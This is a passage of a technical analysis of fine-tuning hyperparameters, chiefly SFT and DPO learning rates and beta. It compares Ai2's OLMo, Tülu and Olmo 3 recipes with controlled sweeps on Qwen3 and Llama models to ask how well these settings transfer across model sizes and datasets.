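The comparison also includes Ai2's Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Olmo Hybrid is a 7B model similar to Olmo 3, except that three of every four layers use a recurrent mechanism called Gated DeltaNet. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, whereas an attention layer accesses those tokens directly.

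| Model | SFT starts from | SFT batch | Maximum SFT length | SFT rate | DPO rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First OLMo 7B | base model | not listed | 2,048 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Tülu 3 8B | base model | 128 examples | 4,096 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| OLMo 2 7B | base model | 128 examples | 4,096 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B Instruct | its Think SFT model | 1M tokens | 32K | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
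| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | its Think SFT model | 1M tokens | 32K | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The SFT learning rates span a factor of 40. Ai2 changed the rate by a factor of only 2.5 between the Tülu 3 8B and 70B, which use the same SFT data and base models from the same family. A developer could therefore be much further off by taking a rate from another 7B recipe than by using the 8B's rate for the 70B.

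The base model doesn't account for the whole factor of 40, because nearly everything else changed too. The first OLMo was trained on the older Tülu 2 data for three epochs, possibly with a different loss. The two newest models had more than twice as many SFT examples as OLMo 2, including much longer ones.

The batch size alone could explain the gap in learning rate between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3*, the Instruct data has 2.15 million prompts and 3.4 billion tokens, or about 1,600 tokens per example. If the token count covers one epoch, a batch of 1 million tokens holds about 630 examples, five times as many as in OLMo 2. The table converts the two newest learning rates to a batch size of 128 under each common scaling rule.

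| Model | Rate used | Square-root rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B Instruct | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $0.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |

Olmo 3's learning rate is slightly lower than OLMo 2's under the linear rule, but still almost twice OLMo 2's under the square-root rule. Olmo Hybrid's equals the Tülu 3 8B's under the linear rule. Neither rule is reliable enough in fine-tuning to show which comparison is right.

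The starting point also differs. Ai2 began SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct from the Think model after its SFT stage, which raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8 in a test on an intermediate 7B checkpoint. The learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$ was therefore used on a model that had already been through a long SFT run. The Think model started from the base model, with a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Among runs that began from a base model, learning rates vary by a factor of 25 rather than 40. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting a model's training data, applied $8 \times 10^{-5}$ and the Instruct data directly to the Olmo 3 7B base model, but it reused the rate, so this isn't evidence that the best rate is the same from both starting points.

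### What Ai2 kept and what it retuned

For the 7B Instruct models, Ai2 kept two epochs of SFT, one epoch of DPO, a $\beta$ of 5 and a DPO learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$, but it changed the SFT learning rate for every new base model.

The unchanged DPO rate is more informative for Olmo 3 than for Olmo Hybrid because Ai2 swept the learning rate again for Olmo 3 after changing how it built preference pairs. In many of the new pairs, the preferred answer comes from a 32B Qwen 3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6B model. Ai2 still arrived at the same rate as for OLMo 2 7B, which suggests that the rate works for more than one base model. In choosing it, Ai2 considered scores, answer length and its own impressions from talking to the model.

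For Olmo Hybrid, Ai2 used the same preference data as for Olmo 3, and *Olmo Hybrid* describes no DPO sweep. The results differed considerably:

| Test | Olmo 3, SFT → DPO | Olmo Hybrid, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 6.7 → 23.5 | 6.7 → 10.1 |
| MATH | 65.1 → 79.6 | 66.7 → 72.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 51.0 → 69.3 | 47.3 → 57.3 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 21.8 → 43.3 | 25.6 → 56.3 |

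Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid had similar mathematics scores before DPO, but Olmo Hybrid then gained much less than Olmo 3 on mathematics and more on chat. Ai2 suspects that the data suits the new architecture less well, and also found that the scores are sensitive to the software that generates the answers. Another possible cause is that the DPO learning rate suits Olmo 3 better than Olmo Hybrid. Two or three more DPO runs at other learning rates could have tested this, since the data and the SFT model were already available.

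The SFT stage gives the closest comparison between two base models of the same size, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. Ai2 used a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$ for Olmo 3 and $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for Olmo Hybrid, a factor of 3.2, although the Instruct data, batch size, number of epochs and maximum length were the same. The other differences Ai2 lists between the two SFT set-ups concern how the training program divides work among processors and saves memory. Olmo Hybrid is slightly narrower (3,840 against 4,096), so a rule that scales the learning rate inversely with width would have raised its rate by 7%.

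This 3.2-fold difference looks like an effect of the base model, and it is larger than the 2.5-fold change between the Tülu 3 8B and 70B. But Ai2 describes its post-training of Olmo Hybrid as preliminary and gives no scores at other learning rates. It also used $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for both the Think and the Instruct stage, whereas Olmo 3 used a different rate for each. Ai2 may never have tried $8 \times 10^{-5}$ on Olmo Hybrid, in which case the difference is little evidence of which rate suits the model.

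### Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B

Ai2 developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models of 7B or smaller and then applied it quickly to the 32B model. It published settings for the Think version at both sizes but not for the 32B Instruct model.

| Setting | 7B Think | 32B Think |
|---|---|---|
| SFT rate | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | average of runs at $1 \times 10^{-4}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| SFT batch | 1M tokens | 4M tokens |
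| SFT data | 45.4B tokens | 45.2B tokens |
| DPO rate | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ | $7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| DPO batch | 128 pairs | 128 pairs |
| DPO data | 150,000 pairs | 200,000 pairs |

For SFT of the 32B, Ai2 tried four learning rates, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, or about 37,000 processor-hours in total. It then averaged the weights of two runs, one at the 7B's learning rate and one at double that rate, so the larger model didn't get a lower peak rate than the 7B.

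The 32B's batch was four times as large, though. Adjusted to the 7B's batch size by the square-root rule, its two learning rates become $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, the 7B's rate and half of it. By the linear rule, they become half and a quarter of the 7B's rate. Whether the 32B's SFT was gentler than the 7B's therefore depends on the rule.

The DPO learning rates are easier to compare because both models used the same batch size. The 32B model's rate is 12.5% lower, but it trained on a third more pairs, so its learning rate summed over all steps was 17% higher. The rate differs much less here than in OLMo 2, where it doubled between 7B and 32B.

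The DPO learning rate differs far more between two 7B models that share a base model. The rate for Olmo 3 7B Instruct is 12.5 times the rate for Olmo 3 7B Think, with the same $\beta$, batch size and number of epochs. The SFT model and the preference data evidently matter a great deal here. Ai2 doesn't discuss the cause, but a Think answer can run to many thousands of tokens, so a small change at each token may be enough to disrupt its reasoning.

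Ai2 treats its settings as specific to each base model. When discussing training costs, it says that post-training theory is less developed than pretraining theory, so it has to run several experiments "to identify the optimal hyperparameters for a given base model".

### The number of pretraining tokens

Llama 3.1 needed lower learning rates, possibly because Meta pretrained it on far more tokens, about 15 trillion compared with 4 trillion for OLMo 2 7B. This explanation assumes that longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage and that a lower learning rate prevents the damage.

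*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) provides evidence for the first assumption by comparing versions of a 1B OLMo model from different points in pretraining. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive during pretraining, so that the same change to them harms performance more. If that is right, smaller steps should help a heavily pretrained model.

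The direction fits Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, but these models also differ in data and architecture, so comparing them can't show that the token count is the cause. The next table compares models from one developer to test the idea. Token counts include the last stages of pretraining, and the SFT rates are for runs that started from the base model. The third column gives the learning rate from which the last stage of pretraining decayed to zero, which is relevant to another explanation. The OLMo 2 value follows from the published schedule.

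| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Rate before the final decay | SFT rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.05T | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.6T | $9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.6T | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.1T | $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.7T | $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1 \times 10^{-4}$ |

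Within OLMo 2, the SFT learning rate falls as the number of training tokens rises, as the explanation predicts. But the 32B had only about a third as many tokens per parameter as the 7B. If overtraining is relative to a model's size, the explanation predicts a higher rate for the 32B than for the 7B, and the actual rate was lower. Olmo 3 7B doesn't fit the explanation on either measure, because it had 50% more tokens than OLMo 2 7B and a higher SFT learning rate, though its larger batches may explain the increase.

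Qwen 3 is harder to explain this way. Its 8B model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1. Yet *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* used an SFT rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for its Qwen 3 models after a sweep, with a batch size of 128. That is six times the rate for Tülu 3 8B at the same batch size, and the run was also about twice as long. A very high token count evidently doesn't rule out a high SFT rate. It could still lower the best rate for a given model, with other differences between Llama and Qwen hiding the effect.

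Ai2 has released thousands of intermediate checkpoints, which would allow a direct test. A researcher could take the OLMo 2 7B after 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens and run the same SFT sweep on each. The pretraining learning rate was still high at the earlier points, so each checkpoint would first need the same short decay to zero. Otherwise the test would mix the effect of the token count with that of the final learning rate.

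### The end of pretraining

The final learning rate of pretraining can't explain the differences in the table, because Ai2 decayed it to zero for all five models. It might matter in other comparisons, because a model that finishes pretraining with tiny steps can settle into a narrow region, where a large step in post-training does more harm.

The learning rate at the start of the last decay is a better candidate for explaining the differences in SFT rate. A model recently trained with large steps may lie in a region where large steps are safe. The two 7B models fit this explanation, since Olmo 3's last decay began from a rate more than three times OLMo 2's, and its SFT rate was 2.5 times as high. The OLMo 2 13B does not fit, because its last decay started from a higher rate than the 7B's, but its SFT rate was a quarter of the 7B's.

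Instruction data in the base model's training may also influence the SFT learning rate. After the main phase of pretraining, Ai2 trains its models on selected data in a shorter stage called mid-training. For OLMo 2, that data includes FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. FLAN made up 17% of the 50-billion-token mix for the 7B, or about 8 billion tokens, which is likely several times more text than the SFT data contains. A base model already trained on many instructions should have less left to learn in SFT, so its learning rate should be lower if this explanation is right.

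As predicted, the OLMo 2 13B and 32B had lower SFT learning rates than the 7B, and their mid-training runs contained two to four times as much FLAN text. But Olmo 3 had the highest SFT learning rates of all, even though Ai2 deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in its mid-training. The amount of instruction data in Llama 3.1's pretraining is unknown, so it is unclear in which direction this would affect the comparison with OLMo 2.

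### Architecture

OLMo 2 has several features that Ai2 added to make pretraining more stable, and some of them could also make large steps safer in fine-tuning. The most relevant is where each layer normalises its numbers. RMSNorm, the method OLMo 2 uses, divides a list of numbers by its root mean square, which gives the list a standard overall size, and then applies a learned scale. Llama 3.1 normalises what goes into the attention part of a layer:

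$$h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{RMSNorm}(x))$$

OLMo 2 normalises what comes out:

$$h = x + \text{RMSNorm}(\text{Attention}(x))$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $h$ is the result it passes on. If an SFT update doubles every number the attention part produces, the amount added to $x$ also doubles in Llama 3.1, but in OLMo 2 RMSNorm cancels the doubling and $h$ stays the same. An update to OLMo 2 can still change the direction of what a layer adds, but it can change the size only through the learned scale. OLMo 2 also normalises the queries and keys, the numbers that attention compares to decide which earlier tokens matter, so an update can't make those comparisons extreme.

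The DPO rates fit this explanation well. The first OLMo normalised the inputs to its layers, as Llama 3.1 does, and both had a DPO rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, though with different losses. OLMo 2 had higher DPO rates at every size. The SFT rates fit less well, because OLMo 2 13B and 32B have the same stabilising features as the 7B but SFT rates similar to Tülu 3's. No published experiment fine-tunes two models that differ only in where they normalise.

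Stability in pretraining is a poor guide to the SFT learning rate that a developer ends up using. As pretraining went on, the size of the gradient jumped far above its recent average more and more often for Olmo 3, but such jumps stayed rare for Olmo Hybrid. Ai2 took this as preliminary evidence that the hybrid design tolerates larger learning rates, but in SFT it gave Olmo Hybrid half of Olmo 3's learning rate for the Think stage and less than a third for the Instruct stage.

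## Controlled tests of transfer between sizes

Ai2's sweeps can't isolate the effect of model size because other things usually changed with it. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues isolated this effect for DPO by training base models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, on the same data and varying only the learning rate and $\beta$.

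Each model went through SFT on Ai2's Dolci Instruct data from Olmo 3, then one epoch of DPO on 258,622 of Ai2's Dolci preference pairs, which took about 2,030 updates at a batch size of 128. Mahadik and colleagues ran all five models at the same nine settings, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and $4 \times 10^{-6}$ with $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They also tried higher learning rates on the three smallest models and lower ones on the three largest.

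They scored each run on eleven tests. Four are chat tests, in which a language model judges answers to open-ended prompts. The other seven, which they call static, check answers against fixed solutions or rules. They standardised the scores on each test before averaging them because the tests have different scales.

### Rank correlation and regret

Two measures show how well a setting carries over from one model to another. Suppose that two models score as follows with four settings:

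| Setting | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 58 |
| B | 48 | 60 |
| C | 45 | 55 |
| D | 40 | 50 |

Rank correlation compares the order of the settings. If $d$ is the difference between a setting's two ranks and $n$ is the number of settings, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here A and B swap places, so $\rho$ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. $\rho$ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

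Regret measures how much the large model loses by using the small model's best setting, as a share of the gap between its own best and worst scores:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score with the reused setting}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

The small model's best setting is A, so the regret is (60 − 58)/(60 − 50) = 0.2. A regret of 0 means the reused setting is the best one tried, and 1 means it is the worst.

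Regret matches the definition of transfer used here more closely than rank correlation does, but it doesn't show how many points were lost. The worst setting has a regret of 1 even if all settings score within a tenth of a point of each other. In this study, however, the best and worst settings at 4B were about 295 points apart in Elo, a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons, so the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's whole gain over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its SFT score.

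### The best DPO rate at each size

The table gives the learning rate of the best setting at each size, in units of $10^{-6}$. An asterisk marks a rate at the edge of the range tried.

| Model | All tests, nine shared settings | All tests, every setting | Chat tests, every setting | Static tests, every setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4* | 4 | 8* | 4 |
| 1.7B | 4* | 8* | 4 | 8* |
| 4B | 2 | 2 | 0.4* | 2 |
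| 8B | 1* | 1 | 0.4* | 4* |
| 14B | 1* | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4* |

With every setting included, the best rate on all tests doubles from 0.6B to 1.7B and then falls twentyfold by 14B. Part of this fall could come from the ranges tested, because the 1.7B runs used no rate below $1 \times 10^{-6}$ and the 14B runs used none above $4 \times 10^{-6}$. In the fairer comparison, which uses only the nine shared settings, the best rate still falls fourfold from 1.7B to 14B. This is better evidence for lower DPO rates in larger models than anything in Ai2's own sweeps. The fall is also steeper than the width theory implies, since the 14B is only 2.5 times as wide as the 1.7B.

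The fall in the best learning rate with model size depends on the type of test, though. On chat tests the three larger models did best at $4 \times 10^{-7}$, while on static tests the 8B and 14B did best at $4 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times as high. Static tests alone would therefore show no steady fall. Ai2's averages consist mostly of static tests, so its sweeps may miss a need for lower learning rates that would show up in conversation.

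The rise from 0.6B to 1.7B is less certain. A smooth surface fitted to the chat scores shows the same rise and fall, but the 0.6B model's chat scores are unreliable. When a second language model judged the same answers, its ranking of the nine settings correlated with the first judge's at −0.27 for the 0.6B model and at 0.90 or more for every other size. Very small models may therefore be poor stand-ins for larger ones in tuning.

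The Llama results show the same split between chat and static tests. Mahadik and colleagues ran the nine shared settings on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and on Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of Tülu 3 8B. The best rate on chat tests fell from $4 \times 10^{-6}$ at 1B to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ at 3B and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ at 8B. On static tests it rose from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ at 1B to $4 \times 10^{-6}$ at the other two sizes. The best chat rate at 8B was the lowest in the range, so it is compatible with Ai2's still lower rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for Tülu 3 8B, but the static result favors a higher rate.

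### Transfer between particular sizes

On chat tests, the Qwen3 models form two groups based on how the nine shared settings rank. The rankings correlate at 0.70 between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and at 0.48 to 0.82 among the 4B, 8B and 14B models. Between the groups, every correlation is negative, from −0.72 to −0.13, so settings that ranked high on a small model tended to rank low on a large one.

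On all eleven tests, the two small models agree even more closely (0.93), but the agreement among the larger ones mostly disappears, at 0.67 between the 4B and 8B, 0.23 between the 4B and 14B, and −0.02 between the 8B and 14B. Ai2 chose similar DPO learning rates for its 7B and 13B, which differ in size by about as much as the 8B and 14B. Given the lack of agreement between the 8B and 14B, closeness in size is not a good reason to expect those rates to be similar.

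The best shared setting for the 1.7B model, a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ with a $\beta$ of 0.01, was almost the worst of the nine at 4B, with a regret of 0.997. The best setting at 4B had the same $\beta$ and half the learning rate. Halving the rate again, to the $1 \times 10^{-6}$ selected at 8B, gave a regret of only 0.028 at 4B. This supports the earlier argument for a cautious rate, since doubling the 4B model's best rate raised regret far more than halving it did.

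One bad run could also have produced this result, because each setting was run with only one seed. The setting that failed at 4B had a regret of only 0.287 at 8B, although the change in size was larger. Mahadik and colleagues also list the same best shared setting for the 8B and 14B models, but report regrets of 0.028 and 0.251, respectively, for using those models' choices at 4B, which can't both be correct. The broad grouping of small and large models is more reliable than any single regret.

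These results make the lower DPO learning rate of Ai2's 70B model more plausible. They also make the OLMo 2 32B's higher rate harder to explain by size, because the Qwen3 trend up to 14B is toward lower rates in larger models. The changed data or the 32B's unpublished settings are now better candidate explanations, although no controlled DPO sweep extends to 32B.

Mahadik and colleagues' results also give some support to Ai2's rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, as the same rate was best for Qwen3 8B on all tests after training on the Dolci pairs. The base models and the DPO loss differ, so the match may be partly luck. On other pairs of similar size the families disagreed, with a correlation of −0.40 between the rankings for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on all tests.

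### The same models on different preference data

To test the effect of the data, Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. The table shows the regret on all tests when a model uses the best setting from the other dataset.

| Model | Best rate on Dolci | Best rate on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
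|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other. This makes the similar reversal in the Tülu 3 70B sweep more plausible.

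The number of updates may explain much of the change in the best learning rate between the two datasets. UltraFeedback has 60,000 training pairs, so one epoch made only 469 updates, compared with about 2,030 on Dolci. For the 8B and 14B models, the learning rate summed over all updates was about $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ in the best Dolci run and $0.9 \times 10^{-3}$ in the best UltraFeedback run. If that sum is what matters, the smaller models would need rates of about $9 \times 10^{-6}$ to $17 \times 10^{-6}$ on UltraFeedback, well above the highest rate tried. All five models would then do best at the highest rate tried, as they did, and the test would not reveal a real effect of size.

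The sum doesn't explain everything, because from 1.7B upwards the best $\beta$ was 0.04 on UltraFeedback and 0.01 on Dolci. The content of the pairs probably matters too. A run on 60,000 randomly chosen Dolci pairs would separate the two explanations. Until then, a DPO rate from one of Ai2's recipes is hard to reuse on a preference set of a very different size, even with the same model.

### Choosing a setting without a full run for each

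Loss on preference pairs held out from training was a poor guide for choosing DPO settings, though it takes the least compute to measure. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat tests and 0.50 on static tests, about what random choice would give if the scores were evenly spread. The DPO loss contains $\beta$, so losses at different $\beta$ values aren't comparable. But even with $\beta$ fixed, the correlation between low loss and a high score on all tests ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the five sizes.

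Testing partly trained models worked better. After 600 updates, about 30% of a run, the ranking on all tests had these correlations with the final ranking:

| Model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

At 4B, the leading setting after 600 updates was also the best at the end. Running nine settings for 600 updates takes as much compute as 2.7 full runs. Early scores are not always reliable. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for the 1.7B model on chat tests dropped to 0.08 after 96 updates, then rose to 0.72 after 144. Mahadik and colleagues therefore recommend using early scores to narrow down the candidates, without a fixed stopping point.

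This weakens the case against tuning DPO on the Tülu 3 405B. Trying three learning rates for 30% of a run each would take slightly less compute than one full run. Scaling up from the 70B gives an estimate of roughly 6,000 processor-hours for the three trials, far less than Ai2 later used for its SFT sweep on the Olmo 3 32B. However, the correlation declined with size above 1.7B, and nobody has measured it near 405B.

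### What the DPO grid leaves untested

Mahadik and colleagues used standard DPO, so they did not test Ai2's $\beta$ of 5 with the length-normalised loss. Ai2's setting is equivalent to their $\beta$ of 0.04 when both answers are 125 tokens long, and to their $\beta$ of 0.01 when both are 500 tokens long. The constraint strengths they tested are therefore in a range relevant to Ai2's recipe.

On Dolci, the best setting on all tests had a $\beta$ of 0.01 at every size. But 0.01 was the lowest value tried, so the best values could all lie below it and differ between sizes. The result is therefore only tentative evidence that $\beta$ transfers better than the learning rate, which would support Ai2's practice of keeping $\beta$ fixed.

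The learning rate and $\beta$ also interact. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. With a very small $\beta$, the gradients can become so weak that the model stays close to its reference instead of moving further away. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam partly hide this effect, and retuning the learning rate can partly compensate for it. Ai2's sweeps at a fixed $\beta$ therefore find the best learning rate only for that value.

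### Tülu 3's DPO settings on a small model

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* describes a 1.5B model trained with DPO settings mostly taken from Ai2's Tülu 3 8B. It used the same length-normalised loss, $\beta$ of 5 and learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but a smaller batch. The preference data was the 8B's mix plus some pairs in which the rejected answer came from Gamayun's own SFT model.

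Ai2's settings can evidently work on a model about a fifth as large. The paper gives no scores for the alternatives, so it is unknown whether these settings are close to the best. Qwen3 1.7B did best at learning rates at least eight times as high, though it was trained with a different loss.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, swept the DPO learning rate on an even smaller model, training the 124-million-weight GPT-2 to recognise questions with the same meaning. The lowest rate tried, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, was slightly better than the others, but the differences were small and give little reason to expect a precise best value. They ran each setting once. Choosing between two labels is also much simpler than conversation, so this insensitivity may not extend to Ai2's models.

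### SFT rates across sizes

SFT learning rates depended much less on model size in the controlled tests. Mahadik and colleagues tried five SFT rates on each Qwen3 model: $1 \times 10^{-6}$, $1 \times 10^{-5}$, $3 \times 10^{-5}$, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-4}$. The highest rate consistently performed badly. The order of the moderate rates changed with the model and the group of tests, and none was always best. They used $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for every size because it lay in a stable range, but did not claim it was the best. These runs resemble Ai2's recipes quite closely because they were long, at about 30,000 updates, and used broad instruction data.

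*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, reports a similar result from much shorter runs. They trained Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and Llama models from 1B to 8B on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. The best learning rate for full fine-tuning was around $3 \times 10^{-5}$ across the range. With a batch size of 16, using that rate for every model raised validation loss by only about 0.005 on average compared with the best rate tried for each model.

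They also fitted Thinking Machines' width formula to their own results. The exponent was 0.27 for Qwen (95% interval 0 to 0.75) and 0 for Llama (95% interval 0 to 0.97). These intervals are wide enough to include the very different exponents that Thinking Machines estimated for the two families.

Even so, the intervals help in judging Ai2's SFT rates. The OLMo 2 13B is 25% wider than the 7B, so an exponent of 0.97 would lower its rate by about 20%, but Ai2 lowered it by 75%. Size is therefore less likely to explain the fourfold gap. It is more likely that the 7B trains well at a wide range of rates, or that the rates chosen in the two sweeps came from different parts of a plateau. The 13B and 32B have the same width, so the small change in rate between them fits the controlled results well. The Tülu 3 70B is twice as wide as the 8B, so the same exponent would lower its rate by about 49%,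 not far from Ai2's 60%.

The best learning rate also depended on the data. In the same study, it was about twice as high for the datasets with the longest answers as for those with the shortest, even though they had the same number of examples. This could explain some of the increase in Ai2's SFT rates from OLMo 2 to Olmo 3, whose data includes much longer answers.

The highest usable learning rate can fall as models get larger, even if the best rate stays the same. With LoRA, the best rate was $10^{-3}$ at every size, but at three times that rate, training became unstable mainly on the larger models. Llama 3.1 8B ended up worse than its base model in all 16 runs at the higher rate. If full fine-tuning behaves the same way, a developer can reuse a small model's rate only if it is comfortably below the larger model's limit. This is a better argument for Ai2's "lighter touch" than the idea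 that the best rate must fall with size.

### The level of the rate

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* is closer to Ai2's recipe because it uses the Tülu 3 SFT data. The company swept the learning rate on 14 Llama and Qwen models and fitted its width formula to the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, the published formula gives $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$, almost six times Ai2's rate for the same base model and nearly the same data.

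Differences in training and evaluation could explain this gap. Thinking Machines trained for one epoch at a constant rate and compared runs by their loss, whereas Ai2 trained for two epochs with a falling rate and compared test scores. A constant rate moves the weights further than a falling one with the same peak, so the schedule alone would make Thinking Machines' best rate lower, not higher. The choice between loss and test scores may matter more. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss went with answers that were judged better within one SFT recipe, but the rank correlation was only −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3 8B. Thinking Machines' formula is therefore more useful for comparing model sizes than for replacing Ai2's rate.

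*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) seems to contradict the idea of a shared SFT learning rate, but the tenfold gap it found between two models probably reflects the base models more than their size. On the same programming examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B did best at $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and Qwen3-30B-A3B at around $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The second model belongs to a newer generation. It is also a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, so it is larger than the 14B model in total weights but smaller in weights used per token. When O'Neill and colleagues tested a later version of the 30B model, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ was best in six of eight comparisons, in line with their ordinary Qwen3 models.

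Changing the optimiser may make it easier to transfer learning rates between sizes. With the optimiser introduced in *TACO* (2026), the same rate, $3 \times 10^{-5}$, was best for Qwen3 at 8B, 14B and 32B and for the older OPT family at four sizes from 1.3B to 30B. Each comparison used five seeds, more than Ai2 used in most of its sweeps. But the runs lasted only 1,000 updates on simple classification tasks, and TACO's update rule differs from Adam's, so the result doesn't show that Ai2 could have used one rate for all its models.
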